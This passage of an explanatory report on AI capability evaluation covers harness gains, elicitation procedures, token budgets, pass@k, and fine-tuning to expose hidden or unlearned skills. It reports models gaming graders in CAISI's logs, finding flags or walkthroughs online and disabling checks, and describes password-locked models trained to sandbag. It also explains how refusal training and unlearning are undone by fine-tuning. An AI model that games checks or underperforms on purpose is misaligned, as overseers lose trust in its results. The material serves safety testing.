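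A large gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps with the task, so any other improvement looks large by comparison. One estimated gain for a math model was 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues found hard to believe. They relied on published results instead of running experiments, and those results often came from models whose developers had used computation inefficiently. The largest PaLM model, for instance, had too little training data for its size. This inflated the estimated gain from chain of thought, which was smaller in newer models.

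The measure often cannot be calculated for agents. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run a program, so no value of C′ would let it match an agent that can. Comparing two harnesses would avoid this problem in principle. But finding the compute-equivalent gain of OpenAI's two memory settings would require training larger versions of Sol until one scored 38.3% in the official harness, which would cost far more than turning on the settings.

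Gains from several improvements also can't simply be multiplied. If better prompts give a 5-fold gain and a tool gives a 10-fold gain, the two together may give much less than a 50-fold gain, because both may fix some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected this but had too little data to measure it. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, later tried to estimate how compute-equivalent gains grow over time, but they also found the data insufficient and called for new experiments, especially on how improvements combine.

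Later research has examined how much larger a model must be to do without its harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which "student" models were trained to do without a harness what a "teacher" model did with one. Students the same size as the teacher did not match its performance. Larger students, or students that could write longer reasoning, narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

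The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the gap. A harness can carry out a long search, such as looking for a route through a network, by calling the model repeatedly. A model that has to answer after very little reasoning can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence. If a widely believed but unproven assumption in complexity theory holds, no such model can solve every search problem of this type as the problems get larger. More training would not remove that limit, so the harness would have no finite compute-equivalent gain on those tasks.

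## Testing for more capability without retraining the model

Zhang and colleagues knew in advance which harnesses they wanted to compare. A tester with a new model usually doesn't know which changes will help it, so she has to search for them. She can easily reword the prompt or connect a tool and see whether the score goes up. But if she stops too early, she may miss a change that a customer finds a week later. If she tries many changes and reports the best score, part of that score will probably be luck.

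### The procedure

Three sets of instructions cover most of what testers need to search for more capability in a model. METR (2024) published guidelines for elicitation, and UK AISI has a checklist for its own researchers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. METR also recommends some basic fine-tuning, but the rest of the procedure leaves the weights unchanged. The combined instructions have nine steps.

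1. Choose a baseline, usually the model in the vendor's default setup.
2. Divide the tasks at random into development tasks, for improving the setup, and held-out tasks, for the final score.
3. Write down the budget, the scoring method and the rule for stopping.
4. Run a pilot on a few development tasks to check that the tools, the logs and the scoring work.
5. Run all the development tasks and read the transcripts, which record what the model received, wrote and did.
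6. Sort the failures by cause.
7. Fix the most important causes and log every change, including those that didn't help.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 until the stopping rule applies.
9. Freeze the setup and run it once on the held-out tasks.

The International Network suggests splitting the tasks into two to five for free experimentation, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The percentages are rough because the number of tasks in each group matters more. It says that tuning on the tasks used for the final score is one of the most common and damaging mistakes. It also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a provider may be running a degraded copy of the model.

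METR's stopping rule requires the tester to fix every simple fault she has found and to address all the major causes of failure, or the five largest if new ones keep appearing. She then declares that she knows of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. She doesn't have to rule out that another team could try a hundred ideas and find one that works. With a written rule, she can't stop just because she likes the score. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering evaluation plans in advance.

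If the tester sees the score on held-out tasks, changes the prompt and runs the tasks again, those tasks have become development tasks. METR makes an exception for simple faults such as a crash. The tester may repair the fault and rerun the task, continue the run from where it stopped, or count it as a success. Counting it as a success is risky, because a model that refused at the first step might have failed at a later one. Rerunning the task is safer, and the tester should report the score before and after such repairs.

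### Sorting the failures

A score alone doesn't explain why a run failed. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals, faulty tool use and mistakes characteristic of particular models. Many of these transcripts run to dozens of pages, so testers increasingly use another model to search transcripts, then check a sample by hand. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends learning the setup first, including the token limit, the available tools and the error messages. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that the log should include the grader's input and how it reached its decision, since the grader may be at fault.

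METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small change would fix it on nearly any task, and "real" if there is no obvious fix. It calls a failure a "tradeoff" if fixing it on one task would cause trouble on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help with that task but might cause mistakes on others.

The table applies this to the payroll assistant.

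| What the transcript shows | Small change to try | Sign that the failure persists |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tool: every database search returns an error | Repair the connection | The search works, but the model misreads the results |
| Lost memory: the model rereads payslips it has already read | Keep earlier text, or have the model save a running total | The model confuses figures that are still in its prompt |
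| Format error: the scorer rejects "1,204 hours" because it expects "1204" | State the format, or correct the scorer | The model ignores a clear instruction and an example |
| Refusal: the model says it cannot discuss pay records | Explain the task, or obtain a version without the safeguard | None; a refusal leaves the ability untested |
| Exhausted budget: the run stops at payslip 180 | Raise the limit | The model repeats the same wrong total with tokens to spare |

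METR gives some signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and it usually recurs in the same direction. If the assistant always leaves out December, the harness may be cutting off the end of the prompt. If its totals are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, even though the prompt includes every payslip, the cause is more likely to be its reading or arithmetic. Failure on even the easiest tasks also suggests a problem with the setup.

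These signs require a lot of judgment because one symptom can have several causes. On ARC-AGI-3, a model whose harness discarded its plans looked much like one that was bad at planning. METR counts difficulty in using earlier information as a real failure, but a bug that deletes the information as a spurious one. A tester can only tell these two cases apart by checking what text the model received. Whether a fix is "obvious" also depends on the person judging it, and a failure that seems permanent today may disappear when someone writes a better tool.

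METR described its categories as reasoned guesses and had not tested whether they work as expected. It acknowledged that misclassified failures can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous task also has a reason to classify failures as real. METR therefore wanted a third party to be able to read the transcripts and check the explanation for each failure.

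### How much the budget matters

Testers plot the share of tasks solved against the number of tokens used to find out whether a larger token budget would help. If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the final score is a lower bound on what that setup could do.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 leading models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks with unusually large token budgets. The harness used compaction, like ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, and let the models submit further answers. For five of the benchmarks, the table compares scores at the top of the usual budget range with scores at the study's limit. The fourth column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, because the budgets grew by very different amounts.

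| Benchmark | Tokens per run, usual and tested | Average gain in points | Points per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | About half |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Most of the newer ones |
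| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | One or two |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

The gain on TerminalBench from a larger budget looks small only because the usual limit was already close to the tested one. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which describes the same research, starts from 1 million tokens and reports an improvement of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only twelve of the benchmark's problems. "Still improving" is also a lenient label, since a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget was enough to qualify.

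Scores rose most consistently on cybersecurity tasks. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Last Ones is a simulated network attack that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of five models were still improving on it at 100 million tokens, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million.

A fixed token limit therefore affects long tasks most. UK AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its hacking challenges, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

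More tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running the code it has written. Models have little chance to do that on HealthBench, although a different harness might have produced gains there too. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also cautions that METR's results may not show the same continued improvement on all software tasks.

A single run with a large budget can be inexpensive. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, though a full test needs many tasks and several runs of each. The security company Irregular suggests choosing a limit by comparing the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. For example, if 100 runs cost $2 each and 2 succeed, each success costs $100. If a larger budget raises the cost to $6 per run and 20 of the 100 succeed,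 each success costs $30. If an even larger budget raises it to $10 per run and 22 succeed, each success costs about $45.

The middle budget is the most efficient choice for someone who just wants the work done. But two more successes occur only with a larger budget, and those might be the first by any model on a task. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore continue past the middle budget.

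### More attempts

Testers can also spend a larger budget on repeated attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, she can estimate it as:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 67%, and it underestimates pass@5 on average because it treats the success rate from ten runs as exact.

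Testers should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Suppose a model always solves one task and never solves another. Its average success rate is 50%, and its average pass@5 is also 50%, because more attempts don't help with either task. A model that solves both tasks half the time has the same success rate, but its pass@5 is about 97%.

Whether several short attempts are better than one long one depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens among ten runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs, presumably because each run ended too soon.

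A high pass@k helps only people who can recognize the right answer, as with the clerk's 20 overtime totals. The budget curves have a similar limitation, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, the scores fell on most benchmarks.

### An invented example

Suppose the technician in the payroll office has 120 questions. She randomly assigns half to development and holds out the rest. She runs the baseline and five other setups on the development questions, then tests the best of the five on the held-out questions.

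| Run | Solved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, development questions | 12 of 60 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| Best of five setups, development questions | 27 of 60 | 45% | 33% to 58% |
| Same setup, held-out questions | 21 of 60 | 35% | 24% to 48% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

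If she repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. That holds only if she did not choose the setup for its score on the same questions. She chose the setup that got 27 out of 60 that way, so its interval is misleading.

Selection explains much of the drop from 27 to 21. If all five setups were equally good, each with a true rate of 35%, each would solve 21 of 60 questions on average, but the best of five independent results would average about 25. By choosing the setup with the highest score, the technician probably also chooses the luckiest one. In practice, the five setups would tend to solve the same questions, so the effect would be somewhat smaller.

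She may also have fitted the setup to the development questions, for instance by adding an instruction about a kind of payslip that is rare among the held-out ones. And the held-out questions may just have been harder. Even without selection, two random groups of 60 questions would quite often differ by six correct answers.

The technician should report 35% for the new setup, with an interval of 24% to 48%. The apparent gain over the baseline is 15 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 30, so the evidence suggests an improvement but is not conclusive.

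She could learn more by running the baseline on the held-out questions too and comparing the two setups question by question. Suppose the baseline also solves 12 of these, and the new setup solves the same 12 plus nine others. If the two were equally good, the nine questions that only one setup solved would all go to the same setup only about 0.4% of the time. That would be strong evidence of an improvement, even though the totals are the same as before.

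### When the setup gives away the answer

A search for better performance can also make a model look more capable than it is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes two ways this happens. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring without properly doing the task.

CAISI found examples of both in its own logs. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. CAISI identified four cases where a model solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. On programming tasks, models looked up later versions of the code or disabled the checks that should have caught their mistakes.

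The harness can contain the answers. The official files for TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, included an agent whose prompt gave solved examples. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that some of these examples came from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only after evaluating the agent, and then removed the agent from their analysis.

Hints from a well-meaning tester are harder to spot. While reading transcripts, the technician might add "the warehouse pays December overtime in January" to the prompt. The hint is fair if every clerk knows this and would mention it, but if she worked it out from the answer key, she has done part of the task for the model. METR accepts general facts useful for any task, such as the date or how the tools work, but treats the need for task-specific hints as a real failure.

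Telling the model whether each answer is right can leak information too. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. A programmer can realistically provide such feedback by running the code, but someone asking a question whose answer nobody knows yet can't.

Several checks can catch these problems:

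- Search the prompt, the tools and the files the model can open for the held-out questions and their answers.
- Block internet access unless the task requires it.
- Run the harness with the model's replies blanked out. If the score stays high, the harness is doing the work.
- Change the numbers in some questions, as in Harding and Sharadin's test for trying.
- Read the transcripts of successful runs, especially on tasks that seemed too hard.

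CAISI has too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it uses models to review them. It gives the models a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and a category for anything unexpected.

A surprisingly high score is a reason to investigate, but METR doesn't accept it as proof that a model has memorized the answer. Better evidence would be a long passage copied from a published solution, or working code written in one go for a task that normally takes several attempts. METR also warns that a developer could make its model look safer by dismissing inconvenient successes. It therefore recommends changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug or the task has become easier for people.

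### Whose use the test represents

The right amount of effort depends on whose use the test is meant to represent. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends that if the concern is an inexperienced person, the prompts should reflect that inexperience, perhaps by using recorded conversations with such users. An expert's carefully worded prompt would overstate what a beginner could get. If the concern is a well-funded group, testers should use more specialized techniques and spend more time on them.

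According to UK AISI, malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A chemist with no programming experience could judge a model's answers well but might never build a harness, so a test simulating this user should have a simple interface and allow expert follow-up questions. A good programmer could generate a thousand answers about chemistry without knowing which were right, so a test simulating this user could allow an elaborate harness and many attempts, but no feedback on which answers are correct.

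Token budgets should reflect what those people could afford. For its tests of autonomous agents, METR suggests spending at least twice what human labor for the task would cost. If a clerk would need three hours at $30 an hour to add up the overtime, the model should get a budget of at least $180. The vendor's default limit could be far lower.

Testers have limited time as well, especially before a release. In 2024, UK AISI described a three-level system that began with a few days of automated tests. Concerning or surprising results led to one or two weeks of manual work on the setup and then, if necessary, to several weeks of testing with experts. This saves effort on models that are clearly weak. But the automated tests may miss a capability that appears only after manual work, and then nobody would start the more thorough testing.

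## Using fine-tuning to find hidden or removed capabilities

Testers can spend weeks of skilled work on prompts and tools and still miss something a model can do, sometimes for a trivial reason. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who introduced themselves that way would have seen weak answers and no sign that anything was wrong.

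Nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Training a model to refuse can also leave very few prompts that get it to answer.

In fine-tuning, testers train the model on good answers until it gives them by default, so they don't need to search for the right prompt. If the skill is already in the weights, a little training may be enough to bring it out. A long run can also teach a new skill, so the amount of training matters as much as the final score.

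### Running the test

Suppose the payroll office has a copy of its model's weights, and the technician wants to know whether the model can add up a year's overtime without a spreadsheet. Which training method she uses depends on her data. If she has worked answers, she can use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce them. If she can only check whether a total is right, she can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the correct ones more likely.

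She also has to choose how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

Next she limits the examples, computation and steps used in training. A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. Sixteen steps of eight examples each would use at most 128 examples.

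After training, she scores the model on held-out tasks. She should also test some unrelated skills, because a model that now adds correctly may have become worse at reading payslips. She needs a separate set of questions to decide when to stop training, for the same reason she needed one to choose among five setups.

### Models with a known hidden skill

To check whether this test works, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know about. Natural examples are rare, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own, which they call password-locked models. They trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

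The experiments used models with about seven billion weights and four main kinds of task. The table shows the results of fine-tuning the locked models on high-quality answers.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder | A few examples recovered nearly all the hidden skill |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math | A few examples recovered nearly all the hidden skill |
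| Finding mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder | A few examples helped a lot, but the score stayed well below the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral | Recovery took a few hundred examples |

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each answer is one letter, which provides little information to train on and is easy to memorize.

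The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models performed better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level. More examples of the same kind didn't raise them to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem will get worse if models surpass the people and models that supply the examples.

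Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but the model has to succeed occasionally. In one version, the researchers ran 50 rounds, each time having a locked model produce 640 solutions and training it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden skill in writing code and finding mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward.

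*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. The researchers used password-locked models and a tougher kind of lock that disrupts the model's internal signals. On multiple-choice questions, putting solved examples in the prompt helped, as did prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's answer. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, did not recover the hidden skill. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked against the tougher lock, and the researchers recommend it wherever testers have the access to do it.

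A later experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of it to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting was an unreliable way to find the hidden capabilities, partly because unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models just as much. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration recovered the full hidden performance of both password-locked models.

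One of them improved by about 35 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges, while the password alone raised its score by only 13, so the training did more than remove the lock. Ordinary models that had not been locked also gained up to 10 points on some reasoning and science tests. These gains may be slightly too high, because Taylor and colleagues kept the version that improved most on the test itself.

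The training examples seem to have to come from a task on which the model's ability is hidden, though not necessarily the task being measured. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had a different password, but training on a subject that wasn't locked did little good. This would explain why Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks did not unlock the model whose ability was hidden on just one. A tester who doesn't know which tasks are affected should take the examples from the task she wants to measure.

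An artificial lock is probably easier to open than a natural one. It can depend on a simple check for the password, and the researchers had usually trained the hidden skill deliberately, which made it easy to recover. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to open as locks added by fine-tuning, though the total was still small. None of these models had been trained to resist fine-tuning. The experiments show that fine-tuning can uncover a skill that prompting misses, but not how often fine-tuning would miss one in an ordinary model.

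### Why a model may fail to give an answer

Password locks are unusual outside the laboratory, so when a commercial model doesn't answer, one of four other causes is more likely.

| Cause | What the developer did | Is the knowledge in the weights? | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Trained the model to decline | Yes | Train it to comply |
| Output filter | Added software that blocks some replies | Yes | Run the model without the filter |
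| Unlearning | Trained the finished model further to remove the knowledge | Often, in a suppressed form | Bring it back with a little training, if it is still there |
| Never learned | Left the material out of the original training | No | Teach it from the beginning, or supply it in the prompt |

"Filtering" can mean checking what a finished model writes (output filtering) or removing documents before training so that the model never learns from them (data filtering).

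Unlearning and ignorance are the hardest of these causes to tell apart, because either can result in a score of 25% on four-choice questions, the same as guessing.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the model on some of the missing material and measures how quickly the rest comes back. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), studies consistently find that models recover much of their supposedly forgotten knowledge after training on very little material.

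Suppose a vendor accidentally trained the payroll model on another company's confidential pay agreement and says it has since removed the knowledge. To check, the technician fine-tunes three models on half of the agreement's clauses and tests them on the other half. The three are the original model, the model after unlearning, and a control that had not previously been trained on the agreement. The figures below are invented.

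| Training steps | Original model | After unlearning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 21% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 74% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 85% | 29% |

Before the training, the unlearned model looks like the control. After ten steps, it answers most questions about clauses that were not in the new training data, while the control has improved only slightly, perhaps by picking up the style of such agreements. The unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. If the unlearned model had improved as slowly as the control, the vendor's claim would be much more credible.

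The comparison works only if the clauses used for training don't reveal the answers about the others. *BLADE* (2026) proposes an unlearning method that scored best of eight in one evaluation, but its score dropped when the researchers retrained the model for one pass on the forgotten material itself. Any model would learn something from such training, so the drop alone doesn't show how much knowledge had survived the unlearning.

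A true control is expensive because it requires training a second model without the material. Researchers often avoid this expense by using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. No model can have read about these authors elsewhere, so researchers can make a control by leaving out a short round of fine-tuning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Its new method slowed relearning more than several older methods did, but the control learned the material even more slowly.

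*RepSelect* (2026) uses the opposite comparison, a model with no unlearning, to show how high the score could go. One pass through the retraining data almost fully reversed the effects of several methods that had seemed to remove a harmful tendency.

Comparing how much models improve can also be misleading if they start from different levels. Suppose retraining raises one unlearned model's accuracy from 25% to 55% and another's from 40% to 60%. The first improves more, even though the second ends up answering more questions correctly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions with nearly the same accuracy before retraining and scores them afterwards on held-out questions.

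### Eight attempts to remove knowledge

Che and colleagues tested eight methods for making the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn biology knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. They measured this knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, and tried to recover it by prompting the model and by changing its weights or internal activations. The table gives results for five of the methods. The last column shows scores on a conversation test, which measures how well the model could still write after unlearning.

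| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model | Conversation score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

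A change to the model brought back nearly the whole score after representation rerouting, although a tester who used only prompts would have thought the method had removed almost all of the capability. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step recovered more than 25 points.

Only tamper attack resistance held up well, but the model trained with it could hardly hold a conversation. The model's low biology score is therefore weak evidence that the method removed biology knowledge in particular.

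Multiple-choice scores need some caution too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on this benchmark, so a model could rise from 25% to 46% by learning this trick. But most of the recovered scores were well above 46%, and Che and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology papers, which contain no multiple-choice questions to learn the trick from.

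The results also matter for models that customers can reach only through an API. Che and colleagues made 65 unlearned models by saving several versions from each unlearning method. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat a separate set of prompt attacks, which UK AISI had kept secret from most of the team, on 60 of the models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might recover. All 65 models came from the same original, though, so the pattern may not hold as well for models derived from others.

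### Models that never learned

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model used all the data. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. A gentler version also used a small language model to decide which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

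The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other choices.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, the same basic technique as the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested.

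When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, the biology scores of the circuit-broken models quickly rose again, while those of the filtered models stayed the same. The articles can't have taught the circuit-broken models the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

Filtering training data has limits as a safeguard. The filtered models used the answer well when a passage in the prompt contained it, so a model with a search tool might find what it never learned. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any part of its training data.

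The filtered models were fairly weak by 2025 standards, and 10,000 steps is not much training. The fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be a bigger obstacle. The benchmark and documents they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Testing gpt-oss before its release

OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined a technically skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

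They first used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, without much harm to its other abilities. They then trained the model further in each field, giving it a web browser for biology and a browser and command line for cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, they used one benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the hardest challenges for the final test.

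The comparison models were OpenAI's o3, whose weights are not public, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that had not been trained to refuse.

Fine-tuning raised biology scores considerably. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. But the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. On most of the tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss had before fine-tuning.

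In cybersecurity, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The model had never refused these tasks, and it failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon. Neither the model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues add that the release might slightly expand what people could do with open models in biology but would not advance it much.

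Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. This strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. But a release that adds little is not necessarily safe because, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, a series of such releases could together reach a dangerous level.

They may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was limited, their harness was simple, and they did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. But OpenAI had only halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and a model may still learn a fact from half as many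 documents. This result is therefore compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove all the relevant documents.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, including better training data for one biology test and separate figures for refusals and real failures. According to METR, OpenAI carried out eight of them, including five of the six most urgent, though OpenAI counts nine.

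METR mainly criticized OpenAI for not publishing clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not whether they justify the conclusion. METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, and removed one passage at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

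*TamperBench* (2026) makes tests of this kind easier to repeat by providing a common set of fine-tuning attacks and defenses. It measures both how harmful a model becomes and how much general ability it keeps. It also notes that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed models, and that developers of closed models have begun to warn that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds. Later open-weight models therefore need new tests, even if a 2025 result for gpt-oss was reassuring.

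### Costs and choice of data

An outside tester without the weights has to use the vendor's fine-tuning service, if there is one, and the service's limits may prevent her from repeating what the developer's staff could do.

The compute needed depends on the question. Sixteen fine-tuning steps on a model with eight billion weights take little compute, and a tester who finds that they restore a skill may not need to go further. Simulating a well-funded attacker on a leading model takes much more, as OpenAI's budget shows. If a small run fails to restore a skill, a larger one might still succeed.

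Training can also damage the model. Its score on the target task may fall even though the model had the skill, or rise while it becomes useless for anything else. Testing unrelated skills before and after training helps to catch this. A tester can also try fewer training steps or a lower learning rate, which makes each step change the weights less.

Poor data can spoil the test in less obvious ways. Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most of the models then won nearly every game. But the computer opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the game it had seen. Winning was therefore very weak evidence that a model could play tic-tac-toe.

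*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on sentences with a similar structure to the forgotten ones recovers more suppressed knowledge than fine-tuning on sentences that only share their topic. This was true for all three unlearning methods it examined. In the pay agreement example, questions worded like the forgotten ones but about another company might therefore recover more than a general article about overtime law. The technician should try both before she accepts that the knowledge is gone.

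## Telling a capability the model had from one the change added

Suppose a language model multiplies 100 pairs of ten-digit numbers and gets 3 answers right, then gets 99 right after someone connects it to a calculator. The calculator does the arithmetic, so the higher score isn't evidence that the model could already multiply these numbers reliably.

A new prompt can also improve a model's multiplication, but the source of that improvement is harder to identify. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. It did better when the prompt told it to write each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. With this prompt, it beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a plain prompt. Flash did all the arithmetic itself, since the prompt contained no answers, but it did not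 come up with the polynomial method.

### Finding out what the change supplied

Suppose a vendor offers the payroll office a harness for working out holiday pay. It contains a calculator, a sheet of the company's rules and a step in which the model checks its answer. The office's model gets 20 of 100 questions right on its own and 80 in the harness. The technician runs five more tests to find out why. The results below are invented for this example.

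| Test | Correct out of 100 | What a different result would have meant |
|---|---|---|
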